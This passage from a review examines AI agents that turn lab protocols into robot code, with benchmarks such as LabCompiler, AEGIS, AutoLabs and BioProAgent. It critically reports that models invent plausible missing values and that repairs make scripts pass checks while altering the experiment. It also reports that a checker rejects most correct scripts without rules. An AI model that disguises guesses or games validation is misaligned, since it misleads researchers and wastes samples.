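
Scores were much higher on the older ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice. Li and colleagues report 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86% for LabCompiler, compared with 79% for human experts. The two tests were run on different models, and the newer protocols are longer and more complex, so the gap can't be attributed to multiple choice alone. Still, an agent reading a new plan gets neither a list of possible errors nor a description of the failure. Laurent and colleagues also note that their benchmark leaves out ambiguous goals.

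### Guess, look it up or ask

Suppose a plan for the Bradford run includes the instruction "dilute the serum appropriately". The standards run from 5 to 25 µg/mL, so a model can infer that the diluted serum should fall within that range. If the serum contains 36 mg/mL of protein, a 2,000-fold dilution gives 18 µg/mL and a 3,000-fold dilution gives 12 µg/mL. Either would work, and the model can't tell from the text which one the researcher intended.

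Choosing a 3,000-fold dilution does no harm if the calculation uses the same number. But the laboratory's spreadsheet may multiply every result by 2,000, the dilution its staff always use. The serum will then appear to contain 24 mg/mL, a third less than the true concentration. The readings will fall well within the range of the standards, and the run will finish without an error message.

Filling in a missing number also makes the problem harder to see. A reviewer who reads "dilute the serum appropriately" can tell that the dilution factor is missing. "Dilute the serum 3,000-fold" looks like somebody's decision, so the reviewer has less reason to question it, even though the number is a guess.

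The LabCompiler benchmark rewards such guesses. A guess that matches the reference scores 2, while leaving a fault unresolved scores 0, the same as a harmful repair. A system that left the dilution blank for the researcher to fill in would score lower than one that picked a number and was sometimes right. This makes the low repair scores for ambiguity hard to interpret. They show that models seldom recover the original instruction, but in many cases a good system should leave the gap for the researcher instead of trying to recover it.

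*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten answers to each question would raise Claude's score to about 75%, but only if someone could tell which answer was best. The models did comparatively badly on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would prefer. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on everyday changes.

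Looking up a missing fact works best when it concerns a product or an instrument. If the plan omits the volume of Bradford reagent, the manufacturer's instructions will have it. The agent must still find the instructions for the right product. Some Bradford reagents come ready to use and others as a concentrate, so a volume taken from the wrong instructions would be wrong even though it has a source.

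Liu and colleagues tested the value of looking things up by giving a model access to their collection of 27,000 protocols. They measured error detection with F1, which combines precision P (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall R (the share of errors caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Access to the collection raised F1 from 59% to 82% on test items made from that same collection, where the model was more likely to find a close match. On 108 questions from LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, access raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%. A laboratory with a good library of its own protocols might see a similarly large gain on routine work, but a new experiment will have fewer close matches.

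Briefly Bio's *Agents and Lab Automation* points out that some facts, such as the intended dilution, exist only in the researcher's head or notebook. (Briefly Bio sells software for checking protocols, so it has an interest in the point.) The cancer biology project came across a similar case when several strains of genetically altered mice fitted a paper's description. A plausible guess could easily have been wrong. The replication team asked the original authors, who supplied the stock numbers of the strains they had used.

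In the project, asking the original authors for missing details did not always work. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or didn't reply. One answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". In another case, the team filled in missing details about growing tumours with its own laboratory's usual method, and a model might make the same kind of guess. An agent that works for the person who wrote the plan has a better chance of getting an answer, because that person is usually available and wants the experiment to work.

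Questions take up people's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L is the loss from running the wrong experiment, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong run wastes three hours and a question takes ten minutes of a researcher's time. An agent that is 80% sure should ask, because the expected loss from guessing is 36 minutes. It should guess only if it is more than about 94% sure. For an irreplaceable sample, such as a patient's biopsy, L is so large that the agent should almost always ask. A silent error also raises L, because other people may build on the result before anyone finds the mistake.

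The rule requires the agent to estimate p realistically, and models can be confident for bad reasons. The agent must also notice that it is guessing, because it won't ask about an ambiguity it doesn't recognise. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly labelled fewer than half of the ambiguous protocols in the LabCompiler benchmark.

There is little direct evidence on when laboratory agents ask clarifying questions or whether they ask about the right things. The main tests in LabCompiler, BioProBench, LABBench2 and BenchBench-Protocol all require an answer without letting the model question the researcher. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that clarifying questions might improve the results, since scientists normally discuss their reagents, instruments and time limits over several messages. ProtoPilot, Jiang and colleagues' system, can ask useful questions about materials and instruments, but these wouldn't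 necessarily reveal a missing dilution.

### The diagnose, repair and verify loop

LabCompiler's procedure is more cautious than its benchmark. A plan has to pass a "protocol firewall" before later stages turn it into a structured protocol and device code. A language model looks for suspicious passages and proposes the smallest changes that would correct them. The firewall then compares the revised plan with the original to check that the revision fixes the fault, that the steps are consistent with one another, and that the revised plan keeps the valid operations, materials and limits.

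If the revision fails, the model tries again with the original plan, its latest revision and the list of problems. After 12 failed attempts, the firewall marks the plan as unresolved and blocks it from automated execution. Including the original each time is a sensible precaution, because a model that saw only its latest revision could move a little further from the researcher's intention with every attempt. Small edits also help, because a model that rewrites the whole plan to fix one volume may accidentally change another.

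The firewall records the problem, supporting evidence and correction for each accepted change. In the Bradford example, an entry might show that the model chose a 3,000-fold dilution because the result would fall within the range of the standards. A researcher who knew about the spreadsheet could then see the conflict. Without the entry, the researcher would have to compare two long protocols to find out that the model had chosen the number.

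Under the firewall's rules, however, the model shouldn't choose the dilution unless the evidence justifies it. Otherwise, it must leave the ambiguity for a person to resolve. A blocking ambiguity, which prevents the system from building a valid procedure, stops the plan, but a less serious one can go forward as an open question. Fixed rules enforce some of the checks, and the model can't override them by reporting that it has finished. Other decisions, including whether the evidence is good enough to fill a gap, depend on scientific judgement and can go wrong.

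Li and colleagues tested the loop on 400 of the altered protocols, using the same language model with and without repeated attempts. A single pass scored 40.9 for repair, and the full loop scored 47.0. The benefit depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Fault | Single pass | Full loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 53.2 | 63.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 44.3 | 53.4 | 9.1 |
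| Ambiguity | 27.9 | 31.2 | 3.3 |
| Missing step | 38.1 | 39.8 | 1.7 |

Repeated checking helped most where the model could compare one part of the protocol with another or recognise an implausible value. It helped little where the protocol lacked the necessary information. Rereading "dilute the serum appropriately" 12 times does not reveal the dilution the researcher intended, so asking the researcher is better than spending more computing time.

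Li and colleagues use the label "verified" for a plan that has met the firewall's own criteria. They don't present it as proof that the science is correct or that the experiment will work. A verified plan may still contain open questions that the firewall classified as safe to postpone. The next translation step has to keep those questions visible, because a structured protocol with a field for the dilution factor gives a language model another chance to fill in a number.

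## Turning the plan into a structured protocol

A structured protocol breaks each operation into labelled fields. In an invented format, the instruction "dilute the serum appropriately" might become:

`operation: dilute; material: serum batches 1–5; diluent: water; factor: (empty); product: diluted serum`

A program with no biological knowledge can find the empty field, but a person has to notice when a number is missing from prose. The record also gives people another level to compare when tracing an error.

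The structured protocol leaves out tip types, deck positions and pipetting heights, so a laboratory can change its robot without rewriting the protocol. This is one reason LabCompiler, the system whose firewall repairs written plans, uses one. Li and colleagues argue that a language model that writes device code directly from prose mixes decisions about the experiment with decisions about the machine. Errors are then hard to locate, and moving to another instrument often means regenerating the code.

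### Formal languages for experiments

People were writing protocols in formal languages well before language models could help. In *Biocoder* (2010), Ananthanarayanan and Thies described a programming language for biology and used it to write more than 65 protocols. A person then followed one of the programs to carry out a complete experiment.

By 2020, chemists had XDL, the Chemical Description Language. It describes a synthesis through abstract commands such as Add, Stir and Filter, which act on named reagents and vessels. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes how a compiler converts these commands into instructions for a particular laboratory's equipment. Autoprotocol served a similar purpose in remotely operated laboratories, with general actions such as pipetting, incubating and sealing. Its protocols were plain sequences of instructions that had to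 name every well, so adding dye to a 96-well plate meant listing all 96 wells.

*Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) introduced LabOP to remove such limits. LabOP grew out of a US defence research programme in which more than 100 researchers at over 20 organisations had to share protocols between laboratories with different robots. It borrows basic operations from Autoprotocol and adds loops, parallel steps and groups of wells. The same protocol can become written instructions for a person or commands for a robot.

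### Valid plans that are wrong

Someone with programming skill still had to write the formal protocol. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to write it. Their system, CLAIRify, gives the model a description of XDL and a chemistry instruction. A rule-based verifier then checks that every action in the plan exists and has the required fields, and that every vessel and reagent is on a declared list. In an example from *CLAIRify*, a poster about the system, the model writes `quantity="40 g"` for acetic acid. The verifier reports that the Add command has no such field, and the model changes it to `amount="40 g"`.

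The model did much better with more detailed feedback. In ten trial experiments, it never reached a valid plan when told only that its last plan was wrong. It reached valid plans for three experiments when given a list of the latest errors, and for all ten when given both the list and the faulty plan. CLAIRify produced valid plans for 105 of 108 real syntheses, and the verifier caught 642 errors, nearly half of them missing fields. GPT-3 knew almost nothing about XDL, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

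One of CLAIRify's published plans passed the validity check because every field is valid, but it gets the procedure wrong. The original text calls for cooling a solution of one compound to 0 °C and then adding a solution of a second compound drop by drop. In the plan, the robot cools the second compound's vessel for three minutes while it is still empty, then fills it and transfers the contents to the first solution, which has not been cooled. The three minutes don't appear in the original, and the plan omits the instruction to add the liquid slowly. Skreta and colleagues present the plan as a good example of splitting a complicated sentence into simple actions, and it is certainly better than the output of an older program, a single command that adds a volume of zero.

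### Following the materials from step to step

A program can find mistakes such as cooling an empty vessel if it tracks what each vessel contains. Shi and colleagues designed a three-stage translator that tracks materials in this way.

The syntax stage splits each sentence into an operation, its materials and its conditions. It also finds loops, such as "repeat the titration until the endpoint is reached".

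The semantics stage completes the record. If the language requires a speed and a duration for every centrifuge step, a sentence that omits them leaves two empty fields, so an omission that a reader might have missed becomes visible. The system then fills the fields, which makes the protocol runnable but can turn a gap into a guess. This stage also works out what each operation uses up and produces. For the Bradford assay, the result might look like this:

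| Operation | Uses up | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute the serum | Serum, water | Diluted serum |
| Fill the wells | Diluted serum, standards, water | Filled wells |
| Add the reagent | Filled wells, Bradford reagent | Wells with dye |
| Read the plate | Wells with dye | Absorbance readings |

If the plan omits the dilution, a program can report the error because "fill the wells" uses diluted serum that no earlier operation has produced. If the plan contains a 300-fold dilution instead of a 3,000-fold one, every material still has a source, so the check passes. Serum with 36 mg/mL of protein would then be diluted to only 120 µg/mL, almost five times as concentrated as the strongest standard.

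In the execution stage, the translator simulates the steps in order and keeps running totals. For the flask that receives 35 mL of water and then another 25 mL, the volume after step k is

Vₖ = Vₖ₋₁ + volume added − volume removed

The volumes add up to 60 mL in the flask and 210 µL in a Bradford well. Adding up the reagent for eleven wells gives 2,200 µL, so the reservoir must hold that much plus whatever liquid the tips can't reach.

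Shi and colleagues compared their translator with experienced experimenters on 75 experiments containing 1,166 steps. Its average score was above 85% on every measure. The measures count overlapping text in each field, so two instructions can match except in one important field, where one has "hot water" and the other "cold water". The translator relied mostly on information in the same sentence or the next one, whereas the experts considered the whole experiment. Their results differed most on protocols that didn't describe the work in order.

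### Seventeen transfers from one sentence

LabCompiler builds its structured protocol at two levels of detail. The first is a semantic graph with one entry for each operation in the plan. Each entry lists the operation's materials, amounts and conditions, the operations that must come before it, and the exact words in the plan that it is based on. Fixed rules then convert the semantic graph into a canonical graph, which uses only 26 standard actions, such as liquid transfer, incubation and plate reading.

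In an example from Li and colleagues, the semantic graph stores the instruction "add 100 µL of blue dye reagent to every occupied well" as a single entry with 17 destinations. The canonical graph expands it into 17 transfers, each linked to the original entry. A person can compare the single entry with the plan, and a program can check that the transfers cover all 17 wells. An error in the original entry would still pass into the transfers.

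When the plan gives no number, as with the missing dilution factor, LabCompiler leaves the field out instead of inserting a default. If the plan specifies that someone will supply the value at run time, the entry keeps a named placeholder. LabCompiler replaces a description in words with a number only if the plan or the firewall has already established one.

Two language models compared the structured protocols with the original plans. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave LabCompiler 96.4 for including the right operations, 96.2 for preserving details and 94.6 for preserving the relations between operations. When Li and colleagues reworded each plan in ten ways without changing its meaning, the new structured protocols scored between 95.8 and 98.2 for agreement with the first one. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the protocols are correct, because a system can misread all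 ten versions in the same way.

### Why the scores can't be multiplied

LabCompiler next groups related actions, such as adding a liquid and mixing it, into execution units. It assigns each unit to one of 45 devices or to a person, and writes code for the devices. The scores for these later steps are much lower.

| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the structured protocol | 94.6 to 96.4 out of 100 | Average marks for three aspects of the translation |
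| Correct assignment | 74.7% | Execution units, compared with experts' choice of device or person |
| Executable code | 63.3% | Only the units that experts had marked for a machine |
| Code fidelity | 53.8 out of 100 | Average marks for how well the code matches the intended experiment |

Multiplying these figures, using 96% for the structured protocol, gives 24%, but the result does not measure the chance that a protocol ends up as correct code.

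Like the repair scores for written plans, the fidelity scores are average marks, not probabilities. The percentages cover different things. A wrong assignment may only mean that a person does work a machine could have done, which wastes time but needn't spoil the experiment. The figure for executable code excludes units that experts had assigned to a person. A protocol usually has several units, and all of them have to work.

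Multiplying could also count some failures twice. For LabCompiler and three language models working alone, the code fidelity score is 85% to 92% of the percentage of code that runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored 42.3 for fidelity, and 48.2% of its code ran. This pattern would arise if code that failed to run scored 0. LabCompiler's working code would then average about 85, far above its overall fidelity score of 53.8. But Li and colleagues describe the measure as a test of executable code, which suggests that the average excludes failures. How far to trust code that runs depends heavily on which reading is right.

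The figures suggest that most of the problems start after the structured protocol is written, and they also support the staged approach. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model inside LabCompiler, produced executable code for only 29.4% of the units when used alone, less than half of LabCompiler's share. The gain comes from the whole system, including its device checks, and not from the structured protocol alone. None of these tests involved running the experiments in a laboratory.

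### What a program can prove

Older formats offered limited checks. According to Shi and colleagues, Autoprotocol could verify only the form of a protocol, while XDL relied on a separate compiler with handwritten rules to detect errors during execution. *PRISM* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, similarly finds little support in these languages for testing whether a protocol is physically possible.

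*Towards autonomous biology* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds more of the physics into the language. In its Biology Protocol Language, every quantity has a unit and every reagent has a declared physical form. The compiler tracks the state of each container and rejects impossible operations before the run. A 30-billion-parameter language model translates the written protocol, then uses the compiler's error messages to revise the translation until it satisfies all the rules.

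The system scored 95.1 for fidelity to the original text on 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*. This score measures agreement with the published paper, so copying a mistake from the paper does not lower it. Song and colleagues also tested the system in the laboratory, which few projects of this kind have done. They built a library of genes for a fluorescent protein and transferred a chemical separation method to a faster type of instrument. One protocol gave reproducible results whether people worked by hand or with a liquid handler. *Culsma*, another formal language from 2026, is likewise designed to produce protocols that a scientist can read and a machine can validate.

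The next table gives invented Bradford errors that such checks could catch, along with errors that would pass the same check.

| Property | Error that a program can catch | Error that passes the same check |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The volume field contains "200 µg/mL", which is a concentration | The volume field contains "20 µL" instead of "200 µL" |
| Capacity | 500 µL of reagent goes into a well that holds less than 400 µL | Two serum samples go into one well, which has room for both |
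| Order | The plate reader measures the wells before the robot adds the reagent | The plate reader measures the wells after one minute instead of ten |
| Availability | The wells need 2,200 µL of reagent, but the reservoir contains 2,000 µL | The reservoir contains enough liquid, but someone has filled it with the wrong reagent |

A programmer could catch some of the errors in the last column by adding rules, such as a minimum waiting time for the Bradford assay. Writing these rules requires knowledge of the particular experiment, and their quality is limited by what the programmer knows.

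Rule-based checks cannot prove that the protocol answers the scientific question. If the researcher wanted to know which batch of serum contains the most albumin, an error-free Bradford protocol would pass every check and still measure total protein.

### When the translator changes the experiment

Some systems correct the protocol as they translate it. *BioMARS* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot for growing cells. A language model turns each step of the protocol into basic operations such as `add_liquid`, `centrifuge` and `shake`, and a rule-based checker reviews the result.

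One step in their test was "resuspend the cell pellet in 10 mL fresh complete growth medium", which means mixing a clump of cells at the bottom of a tube back into liquid. The language model alone left out the transfer of medium that has to come first, but the full system inserted an `add_liquid` operation before the mixing. This change was safe because the sentence already named the liquid and the volume, and cells can't be resuspended without liquid. Choosing an unstated dilution factor is riskier because several values would make sense.

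The checker also corrects volumes that are too large for their container, which is riskier. If a protocol puts 15 mL of liquid into a 10 mL tube, the error may be in the choice of tube. Reducing the volume to 10 mL would make the protocol valid but could change the experiment. It would be safer to report the conflict and let the researcher decide.

On 300 protocol steps, the checker raised the share of correct instructions from 92.4% to 96.4%, cutting the error rate by more than half. Even so, if errors were independent, a 20-step protocol would be error-free only 48% of the time, up from 21% without the checker.

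### Two flawed plates out of 480

The largest published test of this kind of validation is OpenAI and Ginkgo's work on making proteins without living cells. In Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 designed the mixtures and conventional software controlled what it could request. Each design covered a 384-well plate, usually with 78 mixtures in four wells each, plus standards and controls.

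Before a design reached the laboratory, it had to pass a set of rules written with Pydantic, a programming library for checking data. The rules covered the plate layout, controls, number of repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine instructions, and the model could only fill in the experimental design.

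The team found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates run over six rounds. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed 2 µL volume of a basic buffer to make room for other reagents. The design appeared to stay within the 20 µL limit for each reaction, but the actual volume was higher, probably because the machine added the standard 2 µL anyway. The team then added a rule against changing the buffer volume.

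The other flaw was a unit conversion error. GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and the only reagents added to each well were glucose and ribose. The reactions lacked the building blocks for RNA and made no protein. Checking that each volume has a unit wouldn't necessarily catch this error, because a number that is a thousand times too small can still be labelled "µL". A rule that every reaction must contain those building blocks would have rejected the plate.

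Two of the 480 completed plates, about 0.4%, had a known flaw, which is impressive for a system that designed experiments for six months. But this figure doesn't measure the share of errors that escaped the checks. To calculate that, the team would need to know how many errors the rules stopped and how many flawed plates nobody recognised. A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice, but one with slightly wrong concentrations may look like an ordinary poor result.

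### The cost of a fixed vocabulary

These checks work because the language allows only certain operations and fields. An experiment that doesn't fit them may end up as a protocol that passes the checks but is wrong.

In CLAIRify's chemistry plans, one type of instruction was to heat a solution "until it becomes white". The model put this phrase in XDL's time field, which requires a number, so a robot can't use it. Another instruction was to "dry" a solution over magnesium sulphate, which in this case meant passing it through a cartridge that removes traces of water. The model used XDL's Dry command, which describes a different operation. The older rule-based program seemed to handle this instruction correctly because its programmers had included the chemists' meaning.

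The same could happen with the Bradford assay if the plan tells the operator to burst any bubbles before reading the plate. None of LabCompiler's 26 actions describes bursting bubbles, and a model that had to pick one might choose shaking, which could make more bubbles. A better format would let the model mark the operation as unsupported, keep the original wording and send it to a person. This would slow the run, and a model might overuse the option, but the researcher would see that an operation didn't fit the format.

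Li and colleagues expect to extend their list of actions. A longer list would cover more experiments, but it would contain more actions that a model could confuse with each other. It would also take more work to maintain, since every new action needs rules and a translation for each device that can perform it.

The rules in the OpenAI and Ginkgo project accepted only reagents on an approved list, but GPT-5 kept suggesting others in its notebook entries. The team asked it to rank the suggestions, bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list for later rounds. Smith and colleagues report that several of these reagents, including glucose and potassium phosphate, ended up in the best mixtures. The validation step would have rejected those designs under the original list.

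## Code that runs but performs the wrong experiment

A structured protocol for the Bradford assay may list the right reagent, volume and wells, but the robot still needs a program that picks up tips, loops over the wells and sends commands in order. Some mistakes in this program stop the run, while others let it continue without an error message.

### What exposes a mistake

Code errors are easiest to sort by what exposes them. The table gives three invented examples from the Bradford assay.

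| What exposes the mistake | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The programming language | The code refers to `resevoir_1` instead of `reservoir_1` | Python stops at that line with an error |
| The device's simulator | The code tells a pipette with a 20 µL limit to draw up 200 µL at once | The simulator rejects the command before anything moves |
| Nothing in the software | The robot uses one tip for all five standards, strongest first | The run finishes with a slightly wrong calibration line |

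Python finds a misspelt name only when it reaches that line, so without an earlier check the robot could stop with half the plate filled. A simulator, which steps through the program without moving the robot, can find both misspelt names and impossible volumes in advance. It will accept a tip shared between wells even when that is a mistake, because liquid handlers often share tips correctly, such as when adding the same reagent to a row of empty wells.

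An agent that reruns its code until the error messages stop will therefore correct the misspelling and the volume but not the tip. As agents get better at fixing visible errors, silent errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

### One tip for five standards

The invented fragment below imitates code for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler that many university laboratories program in Python. It puts 10 µL of each standard into its well.

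```
tubes = [std_25, std_20, std_15, std_10, std_5]
wells = [A6, A5, A4, A3, A2]
pipette.transfer(10, tubes, wells)
```

Every tube matches its well, and the volume is right, but the code doesn't set the `transfer` command's `new_tip` option. By default, the robot picks up one tip at the start of the command and keeps it until the end, so a little of each standard stays in the tip and goes into the next well. Adding `new_tip='always'` would prevent this.

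Suppose, generously, that 5% of each dose is liquid left over from the previous one. If cₖ is the intended concentration of a standard and dₖ is the concentration the robot delivers, then

dₖ = 0.95 × cₖ + 0.05 × dₖ₋₁

The 25 µg/mL standard is correct because the robot handles it first. The others come out at 20.25, 15.26, 10.26 and 5.26 µg/mL. The excess is about 0.25 µg/mL each time, which is 1% of the 20 µg/mL standard but 5% of the weakest one. If the robot went from weakest to strongest, the weakest standard would be exact and no other would be off by more than 2.5%. This is why biologists who use one tip for several standards start with the weakest.

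If the serum samples get fresh tips, and colour rises in proportion to protein, a sample with 12 µg/mL will appear to have 11.8, and one with 5 µg/mL will appear to have 4.7. Errors that small would not invalidate a comparison of five similar batches. But if each standard were a tenth as concentrated as the one before, the same 5% carryover would make the second standard 45% too strong.

Reusing a pipette tip is far worse in PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA until even a trace can be detected. A PCR plate normally includes a no-template control, a well with no DNA to copy. If the robot fills that well with a tip that has touched a sample, the control may come up positive, and the researcher can no longer trust the other positives on the plate. How much a reused tip matters depends on the assay, and a general-purpose simulator has no information about which assay it is running.

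### Checking code against assay rules

At Argonne National Laboratory, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote down 22 assay rules of this kind in a format that software can read. One requires a fresh tip between every PCR sample and the no-template control. Others cover the order of standards, mixing after each dilution, missing ingredients and drugs that end up in control wells. Before a run, AEGIS gives a language model the rules, a guide to the Opentrons commands and the script. The model identifies the assay, goes through the rules, lists the offending wells and passes or fails the script. (Another part of AEGIS watches the pipette with a camera during the run.)

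The test set had 24 OT-2 scripts. Thirteen contained one planted error each, and the other eleven, from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library, were supposed to be correct. Five language models each found all 13 planted errors, with or without the rules.

Two of the scripts labelled correct turned out to be faulty. Both were official tutorials on serial dilution that reused tips where they shouldn't have, and an agent that copied either one would have copied the error too. Setty and colleagues relabelled them, which left 15 faulty scripts and nine correct ones. The table shows how often each model wrongly failed a correct script. F1 combines precision and recall.

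| Model | False alarms with rules | F1 with rules | False alarms without rules | F1 without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 9 | 0.97 | 3 of 9 | 0.91 |
| o4-mini | 1 of 9 | 0.97 | 6 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 of 9 | 0.97 | 8 of 9 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 9 | 0.94 | 8 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 0.91 | 8 of 9 | 0.79 |

Without the rules, three of the models rejected almost every script. A model that rejects eight of nine good scripts will catch nearly any bad one, so its perfect detection score means little. With the rules, the same models rejected fewer good scripts and still caught every error. Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download, did as well as the best commercial models. It took about 57 seconds per script, compared with 6 for GPT-4o, but the delay hardly matters before a run that lasts hours.

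Setty and colleagues also tried the rules without a language model, using a program that searched the code for suspicious patterns. It scored 0.74, mainly because it missed five of the 15 errors. Detecting four of those required following the code from one part to another, for example to see that a command inside a loop relied on the default tip setting. A pattern search struggles to detect something the programmer left out.

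### What 13 out of 13 can prove

Setty and colleagues tested too few errors to support their conclusion that the checker "never misses a real bug". A checker that misses 20% of errors would still have a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of catching all 13, so the result is barely compatible with a miss rate that high. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 errors and no misses. Running five models doesn't help much, because they all saw the same 13 scripts.

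The models may not have been perfect on the tutorials either. Without the rules, o4-mini had an F1 of 0.80 with six false alarms, which is possible only if it missed one of the 15 errors. It found all the planted errors, so the one it missed must have been in a tutorial.

Each of the 13 scripts contained a planted error that broke exactly one of the 22 rules, so the test covered at most 13 rules. Setty and colleagues say that they measured coverage of the rules, not the ability to find unfamiliar errors. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 found all eight errors in three scripts that contained two or three each, which is encouraging but adds few cases.

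A more basic limit is that the model is given the script and the rules but not the researcher's plan. A script with the wrong dilution may not break any general rule about Bradford assays, so someone still has to compare the code with the structured protocol. That comparison would miss the shared tip if the protocol didn't mention fresh tips.

False alarms also matter more than the paper suggests. Setty and colleagues call them harmless because they err on the side of caution. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's scripts contain an error, and the checker catches them all but also wrongly fails one correct script in nine. Out of 1,000 scripts, it will flag 20 bad ones and about 109 good ones, so roughly five warnings in six will be false. People tend to stop reading warnings that are usually false, while an agent told to clear every warning may rewrite correct code. Claude Opus 4's one false alarm,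 for example, was on a script that picked up and dropped its tips with separate commands, which is unusual but safe.

### Agents that correct their own instructions

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that check their own procedures for mistakes and correct them. AutoLabs prepares experiments for Big Kahuna, a robot at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that mixes, heats and stirs chemicals in vials. The agents write steps in a restricted format, and fixed rules handle most of the conversion to the robot's file.

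The five test experiments ranged from eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to a synthesis with two plates of vials and six reaction times. The team wrote a correct procedure for each experiment, then ran 20 agent designs ten times each. Whenever an agent asked a question, software told it to use its best judgement.

One score, F1, measured whether the agents chose the right steps. Another measured errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial:

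nRMSE = √(average of (generated amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

A score of 0.03 means the typical error is 3% of the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but a single bad vial among many can still have little effect on the average.

The choice of language model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step, cut the error in amounts by 75% for single agents and by 83% for teams of agents. One experiment called for ethylene carbonate from a 1% solution, and GPT-4o treated the solution as if it were pure. To get 0.2% ethylene carbonate in 500 µL, the robot should add 100 µL of the solution. Treating the solution as pure would give 1 µL, a hundredth of the right amount, and the robot's software would not flag the mistake.

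The agents checked their work in two ways. In guided checks, a model went through a list of common mistakes one at a time, such as wrong units, missing delays and the wrong plate size. In unguided checks, a model reviewed the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times. Guided checks improved the choice of steps, while unguided checks cut the error in amounts by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other designs.

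Part of that gain probably came from using o3-mini rather than from the review step itself, because o3-mini did the unguided checks even when GPT-4o had written the procedure. The unguided reviewer also changed steps that were already correct, splitting one addition of water into several, though the final volume could still be right.

The agents could call four Python functions to calculate volumes and concentrations. These helped in the two most complex experiments when there were no self-checks, but they made the results worse in an experiment that used 28% ammonia solution. The agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the function calculated a concentration for the wrong liquid. The functions also relied on a language model for the densities of chemicals, so those values could be wrong too. Agents that used o3-mini throughout rarely called the functions.

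The agents often left out steps that the description only implied. They omitted cooling the plate to 25 °C after heating about half the time when the description didn't mention it, but almost always included it when the description did. A systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the results but overlooked some missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate.

A team of o3-mini agents with tools and guided checks was the most accurate on amounts, with an average error of about 0.03. Its single-agent counterpart chose steps best, with an F1 of about 0.87. Newer models would presumably do better, but these scores come from comparing written procedures. The journal version, *AutoLabs* (2026), adds that the robot's software simulated all five experiments successfully and that the two simplest also ran on the robot itself.

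News coverage can give a different impression. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes the translation as successful in every instance, which is only loosely true, given the errors in amounts and steps. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports the two robot runs and quotes Panapitiya explaining that the self-check can repeat until "the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors". A model that misread the 1% solution when writing the procedure could be just as confident when reviewing it.

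### A loop that the agent can't skip

In *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a state machine decides whether to stop, instead of the language model. This controller has fixed stages and fixed rules for moving between them. A model drafts the protocol, and a second prompt reviews the science. The model then writes code, and a rule engine checks every operation against the known limits of 22 laboratory instruments. If any operation violates a limit, the whole script fails, and the controller sends the model back to repair it.

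Making the check compulsory had a large effect. A ReAct agent, a common type that alternates between reasoning and using tools, had access to the same rule engine but often didn't call it. The next table compares these systems on writing instrument code.

| System | Compliance with device limits | Parameters that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 99.5% | 29.5% |
| ReAct with Gemini 3 Flash | 21.0% | 10.3% |
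| BioProAgent with Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o had the best compliance, but more than two-thirds of its parameters were wrong. Liu and colleagues explain that it wrote simple, cautious code. A script that spins a centrifuge too slowly or heats a sample too little stays within the equipment's limits. BioProAgent did much better on the parameters, but about four in ten still didn't match, though some of these may have been reasonable alternatives.

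The same gap appeared on nine long protocols, which averaged about 60 steps. BioProAgent and ReAct completed similar numbers of them, nine and eight, but BioProAgent got 72% of the parameters correct and ReAct got 11%.

Liu and colleagues also planted faults in code and asked the agents to repair them. BioProAgent succeeded in 90% of cases, and the other agents never did. One version of ReAct, which couldn't stop until its code passed, got stuck in a loop every time. A repair counted as a success if it removed every violation serious enough to halt the run and scored above 80% for compliance. The faulty scripts already averaged 78% for compliance, so that threshold was not demanding, and neither criterion required the repaired code to perform the original experiment. All the tests took place in simulation.

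### How a repair can change the experiment

An example in *BioProAgent* shows how code can run but perform the wrong experiment. A script set a centrifuge to spin at 25,000 times the force of gravity, but the rotor could withstand only 15,000. The agent lowered the force to 15,000, and the script passed.

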